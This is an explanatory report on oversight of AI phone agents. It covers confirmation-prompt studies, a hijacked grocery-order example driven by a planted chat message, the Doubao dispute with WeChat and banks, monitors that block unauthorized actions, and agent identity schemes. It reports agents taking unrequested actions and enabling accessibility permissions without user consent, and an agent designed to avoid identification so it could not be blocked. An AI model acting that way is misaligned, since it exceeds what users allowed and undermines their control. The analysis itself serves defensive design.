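Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

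Even with the best confirmation screen, people approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests, although reviewing requests was their only task. They might do worse on a phone, where they would be busy with other things and nearly all requests would be legitimate. But people may be more careful with their own groceries and money than with an imaginary company's invoices.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry on more everyday tasks. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved these unrequested ones 40.3% of the time. They approved calling the airport to confirm a flight most often (88.2%)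 and announcing the user's trip publicly least often (20.6%). About a third allowed the assistant to read private messages.

This study had no attacker, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to buy, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But participants often approved actions that seemed useful, and an attacker can make a harmful action seem useful too.

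People may also fail to notice that an agent has been hijacked. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use agents that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards, 8.6% of those shown a single disclaimer at the start said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual, compared with 20.0% of those shown a constant reminder and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, and under the smaller set, the number who said so differs by only three people between the reminder and the alert. These figures measure whether people noticed a problem, not whether they approved an action, but they suggest that even a well-timed interruption leaves many people unaware.

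Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on interfaces designed to manipulate users. Hossain and colleagues call the result mixed, because overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

### Would fewer prompts work better?

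Many Android users were ignoring permission requests long before phones had agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions Android displayed when they installed an app, and an experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if they resembled familiar ones.

Agents can ask for confirmation far more often than ordinary apps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of confirmation prompts in a session. In 31, the confirmation prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. Since the sample consists of failures, it can't show how often confirmation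 prompts prevented damage.

Designers often reply that a few well-placed prompts would work better. A phone might let an agent add tomatoes without asking, but require the user's confirmation before it changes an address. According to AppleInsider, Apple researchers have developed a way to classify app actions for such decisions, which considers whether the user can undo an action, whether it costs money or changes privacy settings, and whether it affects other people.

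*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that current agents typically complete a whole task before the user inspects the result, which is too late to stop the agent from using a changed address.

Yan's experiment suggests that showing users fewer prompts may not help them catch unrequested actions. For one group, a model reviewed the actions first and automatically allowed eight of the 11 required ones. This left participants with ten decisions instead of 18, including all seven unrequested actions. Few real systems could choose their prompts so well, yet these participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 40.3% among people who decided on every action.

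Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "forbid" or "ask" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but participants approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Including actions their rules blocked automatically, they stopped 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on everything. They may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the dangerous requests, but the experiment doesn't establish why they stopped fewer. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

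Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire people out, so a short session could miss the main benefit of asking less often. None of these experiments followed people for weeks as they used agents on their own phones, with their own money at stake and only occasional attacks, which leaves the best argument for fewer prompts largely untested.

### What the user should see

The operating system should write the confirmation from the actual call, carry out exactly that call, and ask again if any detail changes. Hossain and colleagues include this safeguard because software can otherwise execute something other than what the user approved. The confirmation should also state where the information came from, who will receive it and what the action will do.

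The confirmation prompt should appear where no other app can cover it and no agent can tap it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that phone makers could cryptographically sign parts of the interface or run critical dialogs in a protected environment.

For payments, the phone should require a fingerprint or passcode and tie it to the amount and recipient shown on the screen. An agent can tap the screen itself, and Gemini treated a spoken "yes" as the answer to the wrong question. A fingerprint is much better evidence that a person responded to this particular request, although they may not have read it.

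If the agent tried to change the address during the dinner order, the phone might show the user something like this:

| Text on the screen | Where the phone gets it |
|---|---|
| **Change your delivery address?** | The function the agent called |
| You asked: "Add the ingredients from the dinner thread to my cart." | The user's original words |
| Current address: 12 Elm Road | The grocery app |
| New address: 48 Mill Lane | The argument in the call |
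| Source: a message from an unknown number in "Friday dinner" | The label on the text, with the sender supplied by the messaging app |
| Your groceries will go to 48 Mill Lane. This will also become your default address. | The effect declared for the function |
| **Keep current address** / **Change address** | Buttons drawn by the operating system |

At checkout, another screen would show the shop, the total and the full delivery address, and require her fingerprint.

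The source of the address is the hardest detail to supply on the confirmation screen. The messaging app would have to identify the sender, and the phone would need taint tracking to keep the sender's identity attached to the address. The screen also depends on the agent calling a function to change the address, because the phone may not recognize the change in a series of taps.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for user permissions with five commercial agents and found large gaps in the commercial agents' usability, transparency and user control.

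A driver can't safely read a confirmation screen. The phone could hold the request until she stops driving, or have the operating system read the exact text aloud and treat her answer as consent to that request alone. SafeBreach likewise warns designers to track all of an assistant's output, including text the user never hears or sees.

It may be better not to ask the user about some actions. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that automatically blocked actions when they broke the user's limits or when it lacked the evidence to decide. The monitor reduced the number of attack runs with unauthorized actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for agents using one small language model, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for agents using another. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, respectively.

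Those results depended on a complete record of what the agents had done. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. The same problem would arise on a phone with an agent that works through the screen. But for the grocery order, a rule like CaMeLoT's could block the stranger's address without asking the user to confirm, and she could still enter a new address herself.

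## Does an agent need the app's permission as well as the user's?

The grocery company has no part in deciding whether the new address is acceptable. Its server receives the same request whether the customer or a program filled in the form. With declared functions, the company at least agreed to let agents use its app when its developer wrote the function. But a screen agent needs only the user's authority and a phone that lets it tap the screen. Few people outside the industry had reason to care whether that was enough until December 2025, when ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released such an agent on a phone.

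### The Nubia M153

The phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on December 1, 2025, with ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant built in. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was available only to developers and industry professionals, according to Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. ZTE had granted the assistant the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which Android reserves for system software. This let ByteDance's agent operate other developers' apps without anyone having asked those developers.

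Within two days, on December 3, several users reported that WeChat had logged them out when Doubao tried to run it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. Losing access was serious because people in China use WeChat, a Tencent app, for payments and bookings as well as messages. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank asked customers to disable the assistant before continuing in their banking apps. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment service Alipay also blocked the phone, as Sacks (2026) recounts in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*.

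WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls. This is plausible, since a system that looks for stolen accounts would react to simulated taps from any source. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) likewise attributes the warnings and logouts to the way the assistant imitated human input. But outsiders couldn't check WeChat's explanation. The two banks had evidently recognized the assistant, since they asked customers to turn it off in their warnings.

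ByteDance scaled back its phone assistant on December 5. According to ChinaZ's *豆包手机助手调整AI操作手机能力*, the assistant would no longer collect the rewards that apps offer to attract real users, operate banking and online payment apps, or play certain ranked games. ByteDance said that sensitive operations had already required the user's authorization and that it was being cautious about people's money. It also said it was talking to app companies about predictable rules for agents and hoped to avoid a blanket ban.

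In January 2026, Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told employees that the company firmly opposed Doubao's method. He called sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", as World Journal's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式* reports. ByteDance replied that the assistant used only what the user had authorized, and that its servers neither stored screen content nor used it for training.

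A month later, videos circulated that claimed to show a security flaw in the assistant. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞，豆包：惡意傳播並誇大風險*, ByteDance accused their makers of exaggerating, partly because the attack worked only if the user asked the assistant to look at a malicious email or text message. But the company had still added protection against the method. ByteDance's objection isn't very reassuring, because asking an agent to read a message is an ordinary request, and people can't be expected to know beforehand which messages are malicious.

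### The argument from the user's authority

ByteDance's argument rests on the user's ownership of the phone and the accounts on it. She doesn't need the grocery company's permission to hand her phone to her son and ask him to order dinner. If she is blind, she can use a screen reader that presses buttons in any app. It would be strange to require the shop's agreement for an agent that helps her because she is busy when her consent alone is enough for a screen reader. A general right for developers to exclude agents could also hurt disabled people who come to rely on agents as assistive technology.

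ByteDance also says it was open about what it was doing. Its team wrote on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that INJECT_EVENTS is indeed a system-level permission, that no hacking was involved, and that the user has to authorize the assistant before it can use the permission. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), a translation of ByteDance's security white paper, describes notices that explain how the assistant handles data before the user turns a feature on. The assistant must also get a second confirmation for six kinds of high-risk operation:

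- changing permissions and privacy settings
- finance and transactions
- controlling the system or device
- matters of legal compliance
- actions that are risky and irreversible
- processing health data

The comparison with the son fails when the agent is hijacked. The user authorized the agent to act for her, not for a stranger whose message it follows, and the grocery company can't tell which of them the agent is acting for. Her son would also be unlikely to change the address because of a message in a group chat.

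The user's consent also doesn't cover other people whose information is on the screen. Sacks raises this problem for bystanders whose data appears in shared chats. The article also describes a video in which a user found his bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. He seems not to have expected this, whatever was in the notices.

### Why banks want to know who is tapping

Many fraud checks assume that a person is holding the phone. CafeF's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp* says WeChat tracks how users swipe, scroll, pause and make transactions, and treats large departures from the expected pattern as suspicious. Machine-like behavior is useful evidence of fraud as long as few honest customers show it.

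Suppose a bank sees 1,000 sessions a day with machine-like taps, and 900 of them come from malware. Blocking them all is sensible. If agents then add 99,000 legitimate sessions a day, less than 1% of the sessions with machine-like taps come from malware. The bank can either block many legitimate transactions or let the malware through with the agents. Sacks reports that banks couldn't distinguish Doubao's actions from the customer's. Losing this signal weakens security for all of a bank's customers, including those who have never used an agent.

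A bank that may have to cover an agent's mistakes also has good reason to want a say over the agent. Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* cites concerns that an agent may see verification codes, and that a mistaken transfer or securities trade may be hard to reverse. In October 2026, there were still no well-developed rules for dividing such losses among the bank, the customer and the technology company.

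### How apps keep agents out

An app's developer can hide content, refuse to let the app run under certain conditions, or look for signs of automation. FLAG_SECURE, the usual way to hide content from screenshots, worked against Doubao when Zou and colleagues tested it, but it doesn't remove anything from the accessibility tree. Since Android 14, developers can also mark parts of a screen as sensitive, so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read or operate them. But the service's own developer makes that declaration, and an app from outside Google Play can make it falsely.

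Some banks check what other apps are on the phone. Standard Chartered's guide *Xiaomi Devices* shows customers how to find potentially risky downloaded apps and turn off their accessibility permission.

| Defense | Agent using an accessibility service | Agent built into the phone | Who else it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block screenshots of a window | Can still read the accessibility tree | Can't see the window, unless the phone's maker lets it | Users who want a screenshot |
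| Mark content as sensitive | Can't read it, unless declared an accessibility tool | Can still read it from a screenshot | Users of other automation tools |
| Refuse to run alongside certain software | Can't use the app, if the developer recognizes the service | Can't use the app, if the developer recognizes the agent | Blind customers, if the developer doesn't exempt screen readers |
| Look for machine-like taps and swipes | May be caught, unless it imitates a person well | The same | People who use a phone in an unusual way |

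Android has a system permission for capturing protected windows. A phone maker willing to grant its partner INJECT_EVENTS could grant that permission as well, so app developers depend on the maker not to do so.

Android and Google Play also limit accessibility services. Since Android 13, a user who installs an app from outside an app store may have to lift an extra restriction before enabling its accessibility service. Google Play's policy now bars agents that plan and carry out actions through the accessibility interface. Neither measure affects an agent like Doubao, which doesn't need an accessibility service. The Play policy also has little effect in China, which blocks Google.

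Phone makers' own agents have used accessibility services carelessly. Sacks describes a study of six phones with AI agents by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank. The agents turned on accessibility permissions, which gave them access to everything on the screen. They did this without notifying the user, so they lacked the user's consent as well as the app's. Some phones turned the permission off when the task was done, but others left it on after hailing a ride.

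Developers can use these defenses to block agents in general, or the ones they recognize, but not to give an agent they trust access to only part of an app.

### WeChat's arrangement with phone makers

In June 2026, Tencent opened WeChat to some assistants by another route. Chang (2026) reported in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were set to support it. Tencent's customer service confirmed the arrangement to reporters the same day, according to Wallstreetcn's *腾讯客服：微信正与华为、小米等多家手机厂商合作推出A2A助手功能*. The integration worked first on Honor phones, through the company's assistant YOYO.

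The method is called A2A, for agent-to-agent. The phone maker's assistant sends WeChat a command, and WeChat carries it out and returns the result. The user can ask the assistant to start a voice or video call or message a friend. Tencent says the process uses "dual authorization", which presumably means both the user and WeChat have to agree.

This is close to a declared function and has the same advantages. The assistant doesn't tap through WeChat's screens, and the functions reported so far don't include reading a conversation. An assistant limited to those functions couldn't read the dinner thread, so the stranger's sentence wouldn't reach it that way. But if it read a planted instruction elsewhere, such as on a web page, it might still send a message to one of the user's friends in her name. That depends on whether she has to approve each message or only the feature as a whole.

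Tencent's reasons for the arrangement seem to have been mixed. Sing Tao Headline's *微信據报与华为及小米等手机商合作 推Agent-to-Agent助手能力* (2026) notes that WeChat had earlier offered phone makers a similar function, which largely stopped working in late 2025 because of a permissions problem. UDN's *騰訊攜手機業升級AI功能 外界推測為自研智慧助理鋪路* reports that the earlier function ended because the makers wouldn't give users' raw voice recordings and voiceprints to WeChat, and it cites an unnamed source who said that WeChat had now given in. If that is right, part of the dispute was over which company would get the data, and it's hard to see how giving WeChat more of it would have protected anyone. The same article reports speculation that Tencent was preparing the way for its own assistant.

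### From asking first to accepting refusals

ByteDance changed its approach when it released the consumer version of Doubao in September 2026 on a second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. It published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules under which developers can declare whether the assistant may operate their apps. ByteDance promised to stay out of any app whose developer refuses, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售*.

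For the first 30 days, ByteDance's assistant would in principle operate an app only if its developer had agreed. On October 14 the default changed. ByteDance would now gradually let the assistant operate apps whose developers hadn't refused, based on each app's level of risk, according to 萬 in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*. Developers can still refuse later, according to 최 in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*.

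This is a large concession compared with December 2025, when nobody had asked the developers. But it treats a developer's silence as consent. Although Tencent's lawyers will have read the protocol, a small studio with one grocery app may never have heard of it.

By October 14, the developers of 155 apps had refused. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66 of these, including WeChat and the game Honor of Kings, and Alibaba and its affiliates for 23. The food-delivery company Meituan, the shopping platform Pinduoduo, several banks and the three big telephone carriers also refused, as did the makers of the AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi. A week later the total had reached 166, and ByteDance had itself restricted the assistant's use of banking, payment, lending and other financial apps.

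The protocol also lets a developer allow the assistant into an app but forbid it to read sensitive pages, enter text, change settings, or take specific actions such as publishing and deleting. A grocery company could let Doubao fill the cart but not change account settings. That would block the change to the stranger's address, provided ByteDance's software treats the address as a setting and enforces the limit outside the model. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, a planted instruction might override it.

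So many refusals make the assistant much less useful than the original demonstrations suggested. At the NaviX Ultra launch, only a few outside apps accepted calls from the model, according to Caixin's *努比亚公开发售豆包二代AI智能体手机 多数超级应用仍关闭生态* (2026). OhmyNews' *'폰 따로, 에이전트 따로' vs '폰이 곧 에이전트'* describes the new phone as a hybrid that works through the screen in apps that offer no connection and is meant to use A2A or similar interfaces for the major ones.

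### Security or advertising?

Critics say the app companies are protecting their business. A shopper who scrolls through Taobao sees advertisements and sponsored results, but an agent that buys the cheapest suitable tomatoes gives Taobao little to sell to advertisers. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, told the university that agents will threaten apps' revenue by reducing the time people spend in them. He suggested that agents' makers might pay for access to apps and share their revenue. In Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L'IA dans la poche* (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC says platforms want to keep direct contact with users because they would otherwise lose control to a third party.

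A reasonable test is whether an objection would still hold if the agent never made mistakes and nobody could hijack it. Most of the banks' objections wouldn't, because they are about fraud, exposed codes and mistaken transfers. ByteDance has more or less accepted these objections by keeping its assistant out of financial apps. Pony Ma's complaint about screen recordings is also about security, but it would apply to any agent that sends screenshots to the cloud, including Gemini, and would be much weaker if the model ran on the phone.

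Apps would still lose advertising if the agent were perfect, and would probably lose more of it. The objection to agents in ranked games would also remain, because it is about fairness to the other players. The refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi are harder to classify. They may be meant to protect the private things people tell chatbots, but Doubao is also a direct competitor.

Alibaba refuses Doubao access to Taobao, but its own assistant, Qianwen, can compare prices, book hotels and order food across Alibaba's apps. UDN's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」* says that Qianwen works through authorized interfaces and keeps a complete audit log. Since Alibaba accepts agents that shop, it may be refusing Doubao for security reasons, because Doubao uses the screen, or only because Doubao belongs to another company, ByteDance. It would be easier to tell which if Alibaba offered ByteDance the same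 interfaces with the same log. Such deals are possible, since StepFun, a Chinese AI company, has signed agreements with nearly a hundred companies, including Alipay, for the assistant on its own phone.

ByteDance has commercial interests as well. etnet's *【ＡＩ】豆包AI手機努比亞NaviX Ultra開售，優先支持字節系產品調用* (2026) describes a test in which a reporter asked the new phone for a cup of coffee. It couldn't use Taobao's delivery service or JD.com, so it suggested ordering through Douyin, ByteDance's own video and shopping app. The other companies' refusal to take part partly explains this, but the result also shows why they are nervous, since whoever controls the agent can decide which shop gets the order.

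Tencent wants to keep its users inside WeChat, but its security objection is still a good one, because an agent that can tap anything in WeChat can send money and messages for whoever hijacks it. However, the security arguments seem to support less than the companies have claimed. They justify knowing when an agent is at work, limiting what it can do, and keeping it away from payments, but they don't obviously justify stopping it from searching for a product such as tomatoes.

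### Admitting one agent and refusing another

An app can't set different limits for different agents unless it can tell them apart, and SAEP doesn't give it a way to do that. Developers tell ByteDance what limits they want and trust its software to comply, but another company's agent can ignore those limits.

A signed identity would let the developer verify which agent is using the app. The agent's maker would register the agent with a body that app companies trust, which would issue a certificate containing the agent's name and public key. When the agent opened the grocery app, the grocery company's server would send it a random number. The agent would sign the number with its private key, and the server would check the signature against the certificate. A copy of the agent without the key would fail this check, and so would replaying an earlier answer, because the number changes each time.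 The company could then let this agent search and fill a cart but not use the address form, and it could block another agent entirely.

Aura's identity cards let an agent identify itself to an app, and AppFunctions already gives the receiving app the caller's package name and signing details. But an agent that operates an app through the screen could withhold its certificate if it expected a refusal, and tap like a person. To prevent this, Android would have to mark every tap an agent sends, in a way the agent couldn't remove, and pass the mark to the app. That would also solve most of the banks' problem with fraud detection, because legitimate agents would no longer look like malware.

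As with AppFunctions, a grocery company that can identify the agent still can't tell whose address the agent is passing along. For the same reason, a bank might sensibly refuse even an agent it could identify perfectly. A company could also use the certificates to admit its own agent and exclude its competitors' agents, however safe they were. Lawmakers and competition authorities, rather than engineers, must decide whether that is allowed.

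### Rules and a court decision

China had little binding law on the question when the dispute began. On the day the Nubia M153 was launched, an industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines under which agents must not get around an app's verification measures by simulating a user. The guidelines favor the app companies but aren't law. Lv and colleagues write that dual authorization would still take time to establish. In March 2026, Sacks found no rule preventing phone makers from granting agents permissions like INJECT_EVENTS, and reported that regulators had apparently wanted to watch the phone in use before deciding what to do.

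Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University wants standards, possibly mandatory, that would make an agent stop at a risky action and return control to the user. Other Chinese scholars would treat agents as gatekeepers under competition law, which could stop Doubao from directing shoppers to Douyin. These proposals address different problems, and a country could sensibly adopt both.

In the United States, a federal appeals court has considered a similar dispute about a web browser. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, but Perplexity chose not to have Comet identify the agent to Amazon. Identifying it would have allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon sued in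 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" and not Perplexity, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim of unauthorized access. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* stresses that the ruling depended heavily on Comet's design. Comet ran on the user's computer, and only her browser communicated with Amazon, with no direct contact from Perplexity's servers. In September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block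 Perplexity* (2026).

Phone agents such as Gemini and Doubao have much the same design. The app runs on the user's phone and communicates with its own company's servers, while the agent's model runs in the cloud and chooses the next tap. An American court might therefore reason about them in the same way. But the decision did not establish a general rule that the user's permission is enough. It concerned a temporary order and the meaning of "access" in two hacking laws, and the case went back to the lower court. The decision also does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, and an app company that loses in court can still log them out.

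The decision also leaves the hijacked order unresolved. The court attributed the agent's visits to the user because the agent was doing what she had asked. When the agent changes her delivery address because of instructions in a stranger's message, she hasn't asked for that. If the law still treats the change as hers, she may have to bear the loss. If it doesn't, a court will have to decide whether the stranger, the agent's maker or the phone's maker accessed the grocery company's computers, and the company's records will show only that a logged-in customer saved a new address.
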